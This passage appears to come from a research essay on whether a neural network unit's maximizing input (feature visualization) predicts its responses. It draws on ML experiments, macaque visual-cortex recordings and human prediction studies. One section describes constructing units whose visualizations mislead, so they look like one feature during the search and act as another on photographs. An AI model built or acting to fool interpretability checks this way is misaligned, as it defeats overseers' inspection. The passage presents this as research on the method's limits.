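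In a very similar experiment, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018, *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*) recorded a classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its top class, on photographs and on noise images. They then searched around each noise image for one that gave higher confidence, changing each pixel value by at most 0.3. The table gives the average confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

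| Training | Photographs | Noise | Optimized noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.949 | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| Also on noise, with equal probabilities as the target | 0.946 | 0.100 | 0.985 |
| Also on optimized noise, with the same target | 0.948 | 0.100 | 0.112 |

The second network was completely uncertain about ordinary noise, but a search still found nearby images that it classified with near-certainty. These optimized images did not resemble the training images. On MNIST, however, training on ordinary noise was enough to lower confidence on optimized noise from 1.000 to 0.102.

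The third network shows that training can constrain what a function does away from the data. This didn't reduce accuracy, since the test error was 8.44%, against 8.87% for ordinary training. But Hein and colleagues measured the highest of ten class probabilities, and only near noise images. They didn't look for the maximizing input of a single unit in this network, so we don't know whether it would look more like a photograph.

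### ReLU networks far from the data

Hein and colleagues consider what happens in a ReLU network when we multiply an input x by a growing number α, which moves it outwards along a ray from the origin. There are finitely many cells in which the network is linear, and they are convex, so a ray that has left one can't enter it again. After finitely many crossings the ray stays in one cell for ever, and from then on

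f(αx) = α(v·x) + a,

where v and a are the weights and the constant for that cell. If v·x is positive, the activation grows without limit and the unit has no maximum.

Class probabilities can approach 1 as α grows. If two logits grow by 3 and 2 per unit of α, the gap between them is 10 at α = 10 (ignoring the constants), and the first class has a probability of 0.99995. Hein and colleagues prove that in almost every direction some class's probability approaches 1, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the outer cell. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this by adding an extra class that dominates the others far from the data. This limits the original classes' probabilities, but their logits could presumably keep growing if the extra class's logit grows faster.

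Images have bounded pixel values, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Hein and colleagues tested how much this limit matters by scaling up random noise until an ordinary network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then clipped the scaled images back to the permitted range, and the networks were still more than 95% confident on over 98% of them.

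A maximum exists when pixel values are bounded, but the search may push many pixels to their limits to reach it. If the search ends in a single outer cell, x* shows only the signs of that cell's weights, which may be barely related to the weights that apply to photographs.

A network's output can become linear a short distance outside the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained fully connected ReLU networks on various functions and fitted straight lines to their outputs along rays outside the training range. The lines explained more than 99% of the variation in every case. They also proved that the slope along a ray approaches a constant in very wide two-layer networks, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/distance.

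This is a kind of simplicity, but it doesn't give the user a template. The slope depends on the training data and can differ along every ray. For instance, the sum of the absolute values of the inputs is linear along every ray from the origin and rises in all directions.

Xu and colleagues also prove that very wide two-layer networks extrapolate a linear target correctly, given enough data, if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. When they held one input variable constant in the training data or restricted some variables to one sign, the networks extrapolated much worse. Photographs don't come close to covering every direction, since neighbouring pixels are usually similar. So even if the property a unit should detect were linear in the pixels, training on photographs wouldn't ensure that the unit was linear all the way to x*.

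Unbounded growth results from the architecture. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose outputs are sums of Gaussian bumps centred on the training inputs. Far from all the bumps, every output is close to zero and the class probabilities are nearly equal. If the maximum of such an output is clearly above zero, it must occur near some training inputs, as Premise 3 requires. Hein and colleagues call obtaining a similar guarantee for neural networks an important open problem.

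### Outputs that drift towards a constant

Other evidence suggests that networks become less responsive on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight datasets using inputs that differed from the training data, such as noisy photographs and sketches. The more easily a small classifier could tell the new inputs from the training inputs, the closer the network's outputs were to the best constant prediction, meaning the best one that can be made without seeing the input. With ten equally common classes, this prediction gives each class a probability of 0.1.

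Kang and colleagues traced the drift through the layers. In a trained network, the later layers mostly respond to a few directions, and training inputs produce activations along those directions. Unfamiliar inputs produce activations that lie partly outside them, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer and the network's built-in constants determine more of the output. In the networks they examined, the output from those constants alone was nearly the best single prediction to use for every input.

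Nobody chose the noisy photographs and sketches for their effect on a unit, so they show what typically happens off the manifold. If every off-manifold input behaved the same way, activations would weaken away from the data and maxima would lie close to it. In the feather example, however, x* is static even though a typical static image also leaves the unit near 0.

The explanation for the drift also suggests why optimized inputs escape it. The gradient of a unit with respect to the image has the form

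∇f(x) = W₁ᵀg,

where W₁ is the table of first-layer weights and g is the gradient with respect to that layer's weighted sums. Every step of the search therefore moves the image only in directions to which the first layer responds. In later layers too, the steps tend to strengthen whatever the unit responds to. A shifted input loses signal on its way through the network, while activation maximization adds it. Kang and colleagues themselves report adversarial inputs as an exception to the drift.

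### How a network processes its own maximizing inputs

The results so far don't show how differently a network processes x* and a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on GoogLeNet, also called Inception-V1. They used class outputs because we know what each one should detect. If the maximizing input for "cat" represents what the network detects in cat photographs, it should activate many of the same units as those photographs in the layers before the output.

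They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualizations of each, and excluded photographs that the network misclassified. They estimate that comparing all 1,000 classes in full would have taken about 1,800 years. For each layer, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the activations for two images, which is 1 if the activations have the same rank order for both images. They rescaled the results so that the average score is 1 for two photographs of the same class and 0 for two photographs of different classes.

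Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, visualizations scored close to 0 when compared with photographs of their own class. A picture made to maximize "cat" was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza is. The similarity rose in the last third, though some rise near the end is unsurprising because the search maximizes a unit in the last layer.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar image would do as badly as visualizations by calculating new baselines from two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is somewhat harder for standard models, and NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class within either set were still much more similar to each other than visualizations were to ImageNet photographs. So visualizations are either unusual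 in some other way or even further from the training data than NINCO is.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell visualizations from photographs, using images from many stages of the search for a maximizing input. It was 99.49% accurate on units it had not seen, which supports the view that maximizing inputs lie far from natural images. It was equally accurate after they switched off the random transformations that researchers normally use in the search, although this changed the visualizations substantially.

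With such a detector, one can build a unit whose x* is completely misleading. Let F be the activation of a feather unit and D that of a doughnut unit, and let E be 1 for photographs and 0 for visualizations. For a large constant k, the new unit

A = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)) + ReLU(D − kE)

equals F on photographs and D during the search. It responds to feathers, but its maximizing input shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues rearranged the visualizations of all 1,000 class outputs this way, and ImageNet accuracy only fell from 69.1% to 68.7%.

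The second construction, which needs no detector, adds units that stay at zero until an activation exceeds anything photographs produce. Searches for a maximizing input usually push the activation past that level. With the added units, all 512 units in one ResNet-50 layer had nearly the same visualization, and accuracy didn't change. A version of this also worked on a robust network, whose accuracy fell by 0.14 percentage points.

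Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces circuits like these. But they show that correct behaviour on photographs constrains x* very little, and the similarity test suggests that ordinary networks also process the two kinds of image differently.

The test covers only the class outputs of one network, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks might give different results. An edge detector in the second layer has far fewer layers below it where processing could diverge, so we can't assume its x* is as unlike natural images as a class output's. The correlation also compares activations position by position, so a visualization with several cat faces scattered around could score low even if it activated the same channels as a photograph with one cat in the middle.

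Geirhos and colleagues regard passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable visualization. If all the cows in the training data stand on grass, a unit that detects only grass might have a visualization of realistic cows on grass, which would pass. I question whether passing is necessary for every decoder, because a template far from natural images can still be informative when the decoder knows its formula. A person who relies on x* resembling the photographs it stands for has no such formula.

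### What image priors add

When a maximizing input lies far from natural images, researchers mostly respond by restricting the search. Nguyen and colleagues describe several ways to do this, including penalizing extreme pixel values, penalizing large differences between neighbouring pixels, and blurring the image after each step, which also reduces those differences. These methods mainly correct local statistics, so the search may still scatter pieces of bell pepper across the image instead of producing a whole one.

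Another common method is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that the search maximizes the average activation over these changes. Suppose a static pattern gives 1.2 in one exact position and 0 in 99 others, while a feather pattern gives 0.8 in all 100. The averages are 0.012 and 0.8, so the search now favours the feather pattern. Because this method filters out many narrow peaks, finding a broad one is weaker evidence that the unit itself is smooth.

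A generator restricts the search more strongly. Nguyen and colleagues describe a network G that turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. The search changes the code to maximize f(G(h)), so it can reach only images that G can produce. The resulting images have more natural colours and show whole objects. But if a unit responds only to shiny green skin, a generator trained on photographs may produce a whole pepper, and the user can't tell from the image which parts activate the unit.

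Fel and colleagues proposed a method without a generator in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023). A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests are). The method fixes the magnitudes at values typical of natural images and optimizes only the phases, so high frequencies can't dominate the image. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents this as a way to keep the results in the space of natural images. That claim seems too strong, because natural magnitudes with random phases produce cloudy textures rather than photographs.

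A linear unit shows what the restriction costs. If wave k has magnitude Mₖ and phase φₖ in the image, and magnitude |Wₖ| and phase θₖ in the weights, then, up to a constant factor,

w·x = Σₖ |Wₖ| Mₖ cos(φₖ − θₖ).

The sum is largest when every φₖ equals θₖ, whatever the values of |Wₖ|. The maximizing input therefore has the phases of the weights but the magnitudes of an average photograph. Two units whose weights have the same phases have the same maximizing input, even if one responds mainly to coarse patterns and the other to fine ones.

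A search with a penalty R maximizes f(x) − λR(x), so its result depends on the penalty's strength λ. The table shows three candidate images for one unit.

| Candidate | f | R | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 12 | 14 | **12** | 5 | −2 |
| Barbed wire | 8 | 4 | 8 | **6** | 4 |
| Feathers | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 | **5** |

For the same unit, the search returns static, barbed wire or feathers depending on λ. With λ = 1, it returns feathers, although barbed wire activates the unit more. An image prior thus makes x* more like natural inputs, as Premise 3 requires, but x* then reflects both the unit's response and the researcher's idea of a natural image. Researchers often make such choices by eye. Geirhos and colleagues chose the number of search steps that looked best for one of their illustrations, and they say there is no principled way to set it.

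Work from 2025 still uses these priors. Zhu and Cangelosi optimized an image's Fourier representation under random transformations, and obtained more diffuse pictures from a vision transformer than from convolutional networks. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, tested images made with the fixed-magnitude method. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they found the six neurons that contributed most to the predicted class, searched for an image that maximizes the sum of those neurons' activations, and ran the network on that image.

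| Network | Images given the original label | Similarity of the logits to those for the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 0.74 |
| Vision transformer | 11% | 0.11 |
| Vision transformer, using sparse-autoencoder latents | 99% | 0.44 |

The same prior therefore worked well for a convolutional network and badly for the transformer's own neurons. Replacing those neurons with sparse-autoencoder latents restored the label, but the cosine similarity of 0.44 (1 would be a perfect match) indicates that the rest of the output still differed considerably. The choice of unit may matter as much as the prior. The experiment maximizes six units together and measures only the network's output, not how well any one unit's x* predicts that unit's activations.

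### Text inputs

For language models, it is harder to say whether x* is far from natural inputs. One can count the words that differ, but adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. One can instead measure distance between the lists of numbers that represent tokens (words or pieces of words) inside the model, but a gradient search over those numbers can end at a point between tokens that doesn't correspond to any text.

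A search restricted to real tokens avoids this but still leaves plenty of room for the selection effect, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, and almost none of them is a sentence anyone would write. The counterpart of an image prior would be a penalty on strings to which a language model assigns low probability. It would have the same drawback, since the result would depend partly on that model's probabilities. The drift towards a constant offers little reassurance here either. Kang and colleagues tested only one text dataset, of Amazon reviews, and observed the drift on reviews that differed from the training data, not on strings that a search had optimized.

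## Measured responses around the peak in artificial units and visual neurons

Researchers can measure how a unit's activation falls away from its peak, rather than infer it from general biases. Much of this work comes from neuroscience, where an experimenter may know which image makes a neuron in the visual cortex fire most without knowing how the neuron responds to other images. *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream* (Wang and Ponce, 2022) treats a neuron's response as a height over the space of all images and calls the result the neuron's tuning landscape. Its highest peak is at the maximizing input x*.

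### Mapping a neuron's landscape

Experimenters have no gradient to follow in a brain, so they search for x* by trial and error. Wang and Ponce implanted electrodes in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys and showed them pictures that a generator made from codes of 4,096 numbers. Each picture appeared for a tenth of a second while the electrodes recorded the firing rate of a neuron or small cluster of neurons. An evolutionary algorithm used the firing rates as scores and proposed new codes likely to score higher. The firing rate usually levelled off after about half an hour.

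The second step maps responses around the peak. The codes tried during the search form a path through the 4,096-dimensional code space. Wang and Ponce found the three directions in which this path extends furthest. In the space spanned by those directions, they placed a sphere centred on the origin, with a radius equal to the length of the final code. They used a sphere because changing a code's length mostly changes the picture's contrast. They then chose a grid of points spaced 18° apart on the hemisphere around the peak, showed the monkey the corresponding pictures, and recorded the response to each.

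*Charting the Landscape of Ventral Stream Neural Code on Generative Image Manifolds* (Wang, 2023) reports results for 110 such maps. In 96 of them, responses varied significantly more smoothly than when they were randomly shuffled among the pictures. A bell-shaped function explained a median of 72% of the variation in a map, and random fluctuations in firing limited any function to about 88%. Most of the fitted bells had a single peak and fell at roughly similar rates in all directions.

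The recordings came from V1, the first cortical stage of vision (including some sites near its border with V2, the next area), from V4, an intermediate area, and from the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage. The fitted function is a bell with sharpness κ. If the bell is perfectly round, the response above baseline at an angle θ from the peak is proportional to exp(κ cos θ), so we can calculate the angle at which it falls to half its peak value.

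| Area | Average κ | Angle at which a round bell with this κ falls to half | Rise in firing with a restricted search, relative to the full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1/V2 | 0.72 | 88° | 1.01 |
| V4 | 1.82 | 52° | 0.84 |
| IT | 3.19 | 38° | 0.71 |

The last column comes from searches restricted to 50 randomly chosen dimensions of the code space. Those dimensions will almost never contain the image that the full search finds, but V1 neurons fired just as much to the images the restricted searches found. Many different images must therefore excite a V1 neuron about equally, and most of the detail in any one of them is irrelevant to the neuron. IT neurons are more selective, so more of the detail in their x* probably matters.

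### Contour lines on the maps

Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, analysed 90 of these maps using level sets. A level set contains all the images that produce the same activation, like a contour line on a hiking map. Just below an isolated peak, the contour is a single closed loop. Further down, it breaks up when it reaches the edge of the map or when a second peak appears.

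For each map, they drew contours at 21 heights and recorded the lowest one that was still a single loop. This height decreased from V1 through V4 to posterior IT, with a Spearman correlation of −0.57 between height and stage. Neurons at later stages more often had a single, narrow peak, while V1 neurons more often had several peaks within a region of high response. Units in a robust ResNet50 showed a similar trend from early to late layers, with a correlation of −0.59.

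Noise may explain part of the irregularity in V1. Wang estimates that it limited the explainable variation to 74% in V1, compared with 88% to 89% in the other two areas. But the network's units have no such noise, so noise cannot explain the network's trend.

Bell-shaped maps don't seem to require adversarial training either. Wang repeated the mapping on ordinary image classifiers. In VGG-16, the bell-shaped function explained 92% of the variation on average across 427 units. Peaks became sharper with depth in VGG-16, AlexNet, ResNet50, ResNet-101 and DenseNet.

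This is the most direct support so far for slow variation around x* in ordinary networks, but it covers only two dimensions of a space with thousands. The search path also determines the map's directions, and the generator produces every picture on the map. Adversarial examples involve fine patterns that the generator may be unable to produce, so a unit's response could vary smoothly across the map and still drop sharply in a direction the map leaves out.

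### How round the peak is

To look beyond two dimensions, Wang and Ponce searched the generator's whole code space for images at a chosen activation level. They studied 60 units in each of six layers of the robust ResNet50. After finding a unit's x*, they looked for a code z that minimizes

|f(G(z)) − c| + βD(G(z), x*),

where G is the generator, c is the chosen activation and D is a distance between images. The first term keeps the activation close to c. With a positive β, the search finds an image as near to x* as possible, and with a negative β one as far away as possible. Starting at x* keeps the search on the slopes of that peak. The whole study took 792,000 searches.

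The ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest measures how round the peak is. If the activation falls at the same rate in all directions, the ratio is 1. In the penultimate layer it averaged 1.77, with a standard deviation of 0.46. We can convert this into a ratio of curvatures. Suppose the activation near the peak is

f(x) ≈ f(x*) − kD²/2,

where the curvature k depends on the direction. The activation then reaches c at a distance of √(2(f(x*) − c)/k), so a distance ratio of 1.77 means that k is about 3.1 times as large in the steepest direction as in the flattest. For a function of so many variables, this is remarkably even. In middle layers the ratio was much larger, because some directions were very steep and others almost flat.

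Near a round peak, the user needs only one curve that gives the activation at each distance from x*, since the direction hardly matters. This is the "stored picture" type of unit from the discussion of simplicity, and it is what Premise 1 would need to make extrapolation easy. (The user would still have to measure the curve on a few images, because x* alone doesn't reveal how wide the peak is.)

The result depends heavily on how we measure distance. Wang and Ponce used LPIPS, which compares two images by their activations in a convolutional network and is adjusted to match human judgments of similarity. A late unit's peak may look round partly because LPIPS relies on features similar to the unit's own. The same peak could be long and thin in pixel distance.

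Wang measured curvature at the activation peaks of units in AlexNet, an ordinary classifier, using distance in the generator's code space and covering five units in each of eight layers. The curvatures at a unit's peak spanned four to nine orders of magnitude. Even with a span of four, a given drop in activation would occur about 100 times farther from the peak in the flattest direction than in the steepest. Much of this variation comes from the generator, since many changes to the code hardly alter the picture or the activation. The activation may therefore fall off evenly with perceived changes to the picture but very unevenly with changes to the code.

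The study's design also favours smoothness, because the generator limits the search to fairly natural changes and the network's training penalized sensitivity to small changes. The value of 1.77 is more likely to be too low than too high, because a search that stops early misses both the farthest and the nearest image.

### Several peaks

Wang and Ponce also started searches from random codes and looked for the image farthest from x* at the same activation. These searches reached images farther from x* than searches starting at x* did, by a factor that averaged 1.53 and 1.62 in two middle layers and was larger in later ones. Wang and Ponce conclude that a unit generally has several peaks. Ridges of high activation partly connect the peaks in middle layers, while the peaks in late layers are more isolated.

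This conclusion assumes that a search starting at x* can reach every image connected to it at the same activation. A search that got stuck would produce a ratio above 1 even if the unit had only one peak. Still, the finding is consistent with the CaffeNet unit's responses to both human and lion faces.

For late units, then, x* is a good guide only to the images near it. The monkey data allow a rough estimate of how near they must be. Wang plotted firing rate against LPIPS distance D from each neuron's best image and divided the area under the curve by its height, which gave about 0.37. A bell curve exp(−D²/2σ²) has this area if σ is about 0.3.

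| LPIPS distance from x* | What lies at this distance | Share of the peak response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | | 80% |
| 0.36 | A photograph's nearest neighbour among 50,000 others, on average | 49% |
| 0.56 | Two random photographs, on average | 18% |

Even if x* were itself a photograph, the bell would put the photograph nearest to it, out of 50,000, just below the midpoint. Anyone relying on this bell would therefore predict weak responses to almost all photographs.

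Now suppose the unit has a second peak, 90% as high as the first, at a photograph 0.56 away from x*. The user predicts 18% and the true value is 90%, so even the coarse prediction is wrong. Starting the search from many random images can reveal more peaks, but the user can't know when all of them have been found.

Visual neurons respond strongly to many photographs that have little in common. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (Wang and Ponce, 2026) mentions a neuron that might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. A single bell-shaped curve over whole-image distance can't account for this. The neuron may have separate peaks for unrelated things, as we would expect from superposition, or it may respond to a small detail that all three pictures share. The second would be much better for extrapolation, if the user can identify the detail.

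### Searching with two generators

To distinguish these possibilities, the 2026 study ran two image searches in parallel on the same neuron. One used the earlier generator, whose pictures look like textures, and the other used BigGAN, which makes realistic pictures of objects. The comparison covers 154 sessions in two monkeys.

The two searches often produced very different pictures with similar details. For one site in posterior IT, the first generator produced a brown curved surface, and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass with a similar curved edge at its neck. The site responded about equally to both. Wang and Ponce also estimated which regions of each picture best explained the neuron's firing. The median correlation between these regions was 0.13 for pairs of pictures from the same site and 0.004 for pairs from different sites. They favour the explanation that neurons respond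 to shared local features, but don't rule out superposition.

The evidence for shared features is statistically clear but a weak basis for prediction. When a network was used to compare whole pictures, the average similarity was 0.414 for two pictures from the same site and 0.397 for two from different sites, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Comparing whole pictures probably understates the similarity of pictures that share only a small detail, but a user who has seen only a brown surface would hardly predict a strong response to a bird.

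The choice of generator also affects whether the search finds a peak at all.

| Area | Successful texture searches | Successful object searches |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In artificial networks, the texture generator led to higher activations in every layer tested, including the final classification layer. The gap was smaller in the last layers.

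The success of a search also affects the shape of the responses around its final image. In further experiments, Wang and Ponce moved away from the final BigGAN image in 10 to 20 perpendicular directions and measured the neuron's response along each one. After searches that had strongly raised the firing rate, 52% of the response curves with a significant change were bell-shaped and 12% were ramps, which only rise or only fall. After weaker searches, 25% were bell-shaped and 36% were ramps.

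A neuron can look like a linear unit away from its peak response and like a template for one particular image near it. If a search for the maximizing input stops short of the peak, a user who mistakes the endpoint for the peak will choose the wrong formula for extrapolating the neuron's responses.

Even after the successful searches, responses changed significantly along only 342 of 660 lines, although the researchers had made the visible changes similar in size along all of them. Noise may have hidden some effects, but real neurons could also be insensitive to many changes around their best image, which would make their peaks less round than those of the robust network's late units.

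### Images that suppress a neuron

Knowing every peak would still not explain the low responses. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) show that many neurons in V1 and V4 fire at a moderate rate while the monkey looks at a grey screen. Some images raise the rate and others push it below that baseline, so we can't assume that an image unlike x* simply leaves a neuron inactive.

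Karantzas and colleagues could not show a monkey a million pictures, so they trained "digital twins", networks that predict each neuron's response to an image. They kept the 443 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons whose twins predicted new responses well enough, and ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through those twins. They classed neurons as sparse if their predicted responses were strong for only a few photographs, and the others, 315 in V1 and 168 in V4, as non-sparse.

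For non-sparse neurons, the photographs that activated a neuron least were about as similar to each other as those that activated it most. For example, a V4 neuron's least activating photographs might share a texture or combination of colours. Karantzas and colleagues saw no consistent relationship between what excites a neuron and what suppresses it, although they haven't yet measured this systematically. They also found neurons that respond strongly to the same images but have different least activating images.

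Those neurons are a biological counterpart to f₁ and f₂, but without even a shared minimum.

Karantzas and colleagues then tested how well the two extremes predict responses to all other images. For each V4 neuron, they took the most and least activating images from a set of about 200,000 computer-rendered scenes. They scored every scene by its similarity to each of these two images, using a measure based on human judgments, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the twin's response from the two scores.

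| Images used for comparison | Variation explained, non-sparse | Variation explained, sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least activating | 23% | 13% |
| Two random images | 4% | 2% |

Replacing only the least activating image with a random one made the predictions significantly worse for non-sparse neurons but hardly changed them for sparse ones. If a neuron is silent most of the time, guessing that it will stay near baseline for any input unlike x* works fairly well. For the other neurons, the user also needs to know what suppresses them.

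The formula explained only 23% of the variation in responses, even though the test avoided several difficulties that users of feature visualization face. The extreme images came from the same set as the images to be predicted, so they weren't off-manifold, and the researchers fitted the formula separately to each neuron's responses. A better similarity measure might explain more. The formula predicted the responses of V1 neurons less accurately than those of V4 neurons, probably because the measure captures simple edges less well.

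These are mostly predictions by the twins. Karantzas and colleagues checked them against recorded responses to 75 test images in V1 and 150 in V4. In non-sparse neurons, the image with the lowest predicted response tended to produce firing below baseline. In sparse neurons, the recorded responses to that image were spread almost evenly from lowest to highest, because near-silent responses differ little from one another.

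In artificial networks, a ReLU cuts off this lower end at zero. A logit has no lower limit, so particular features could push it far below its usual value. To find those features, a user would have to run the search again and minimize the activation, because x* shows only what raises it.

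## Whether people can predict a unit's responses from its maximizing inputs

People might predict a unit's activations well from a maximizing input x* even if the argument's premises fail and the unit is steep, complicated or untested near x*. Since 2020, researchers have tested directly whether people can make such predictions by showing them feature visualizations and asking how a unit responds to photographs.

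### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) introduced a task that several later studies build on. A participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it very little. These are either photographs or synthetic images made by maximizing or minimizing the unit's activation. The participant then picks which of two new photographs they think activates the unit more. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

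All the units were GoogLeNet channels. Ten people who knew about such networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. The second had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, and covered 80 channels.

| Reference images shown | Accuracy, synthetic | Accuracy, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating (first experiment) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating (second experiment) | 72% | 91% |
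| One strongly activating (second experiment) | about 65% | 73% |

Without reference images, participants in the first experiment performed close to chance, so they couldn't reliably work out the answer from the two photographs alone. Experts did no better than laypeople.

The last row most closely matches the argument for extrapolation, because the participant gets only a single x*. If people either know the answer or guess at random, an accuracy of 65% means they know it in 30% of trials, and an accuracy of 82% means they know it in 64%.

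The weakly activating images contribute to the higher scores. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the task with photographs as references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's activation range. Participants should then have performed at chance, but they chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. Apparently, they could rule out one photograph because it resembled the weakly activating images. Some participants in Borowski and colleagues' study reported using this strategy.

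Photographs have an advantage as references because they come from the same end of the activation range as the photograph to be identified. Borowski and colleagues reply that users want to understand responses to natural inputs anyway. For one channel, only four of ten participants answered correctly with synthetic images, but nine did with photographs. People could predict that channel's responses, but its maximizing inputs were a poor guide.

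The synthetic images produced activations about ten times as high as the photographs did. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the search at the activation level that photographs reach, the synthetic images had little contrast and hardly any meaningful features. This suggests that synthetic images help people predict a unit's responses by serving as templates, and not because x* lies near the photographs.

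### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Olah and colleagues expected optimization to separate what causes an activation, such as a bird, from what merely accompanies it, such as a branch. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to pick the copy that activates the channel more. For example, someone who knows that the channel responds to birds should pick the copy in which the bird is still visible.

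The experiment covered 18 channels, with 50 online participants for each type of reference image. Accuracy was 67% with synthetic images and 60% with no reference images. It was 66% to 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred except for the most important patch. Two of the researchers also did the task and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

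*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, measures the usefulness of an explanation by how much it raises the accuracy of people's predictions. The synthetic images raised accuracy by 7 points in this experiment, compared with roughly 30 in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment. They helped no more than photographs did, so this experiment gives no evidence that optimization provides the special causal information it was supposed to.

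People's own knowledge of photographs helped them more than the visualizations did, raising their accuracy from 50% to 60% without any reference image. Two simple rules each reached 63%, one choosing the copy that hides less of the main object and the other choosing the copy whose covered area has less contrast.

Such knowledge also matters when people do use a visualization. Someone who sees a furry texture in x* and picks a photograph of a dog is relying on years of seeing fur from different angles and in different light. That experience is not contained in x* and does not follow from the unit's smoothness. People's accuracy therefore measures how well the unit suits human vision. The unit's slow variation in pixel space probably contributes little, because x* and the photographs are too far apart for the earlier bounds to guarantee anything useful.

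### Photographs away from the extremes

Borowski and colleagues wanted to measure people's best possible performance, so they chose very easy pairs. With nine reference images of each kind, the weakly activating photograph was always among the bottom 20 of 50,000, and the strongly activating one ranked between 91st and 110th from the top. For any one channel, 99.9% of the photographs could never appear in a pair.

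The units f₁ and f₂ from the impossibility proof both respond to bright photographs and share a maximizing input. If every pair consists of one photograph at the unit's minimum response and one at its maximum, a participant who always picks the brighter photograph scores 100% on both units. Yet the units respond in opposite ways to a photograph with a brightness of 0.5, and the participant doesn't know which unit responds which way. A participant can therefore score perfectly and still fail the coarse prediction on ordinary photographs.

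In their 2023 comparison of nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues made the pairs less extreme by keeping the same reference images but drawing the photographs in the middle from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very end. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of others do, but accuracy with synthetic reference images fell close to chance. Accuracy also dropped sharply with photographs as references, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, where they used only photographs as references.

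This is the strongest human evidence against the argument's conclusion, since most of the photographs a user might ask about are even less extreme. The evidence comes from only two networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained with CLIP, a method that matches images to captions. People might have done better with GoogLeNet and the robust ResNet-50, whose visualizations had helped them most in the easy task.

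The harder photographs may activate the unit for a different reason than the reference images do, which would make the task unfair. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that they expect the same behaviour throughout, because the units' activations across photographs have a single peak and taper off smoothly. But a unit that responds to either of two templates can also have such a distribution, and its maximizing input may show only the stronger template. Whatever the cause, a user who wants to extrapolate needs to predict the unit's activations on the harder photographs.

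### Larger and newer networks

The nine networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and were trained on one million to 400 million images. For each network, at least 63 people answered questions about 84 randomly chosen units. With photographs as references, accuracy on the easy task was around 80% for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. With synthetic images, accuracy tended to be lower for networks that classify ImageNet more accurately. People predicted no network's units better than GoogLeNet's, and they did worse on the newest networks, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers.

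These results fit poorly with the idea that smoothness makes units predictable. Vasudeva and colleagues found that transformers' outputs are less sensitive to noise than those of convolutional networks, which might suggest that maximizing inputs would be more informative for transformers. However, hidden units may not share the output's low sensitivity. Zimmermann and colleagues also point out that there was no generally accepted way to make feature visualizations for vision transformers, so poor visualizations could explain part of the transformers' low scores with synthetic images.

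In 2026, Colin and colleagues ran a larger test of newer networks, using sparse-autoencoder latents instead of individual neurons. For each latent, participants saw a maximizing image made with the fixed-magnitude method, nine photographs that strongly activate the latent, and heatmaps showing where it is active in those photographs. Some participants then clicked where in a new photograph they expected the latent to be active. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is a perfect click, the medians for six vision transformers ranged from 71 to 86. A network trained on labelled images scored highest, while four general-purpose networks of similar size scored between 71 and 80. Performance on other tasks did not explain the differences.

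People can do fairly well on current networks when they have several kinds of evidence. But we can't tell from the study how much the maximizing image helped and how much the photographs and heatmaps did. Clicking on the right place is also a different skill from predicting how active the latent is, or whether it is active at all.

### Automated judges

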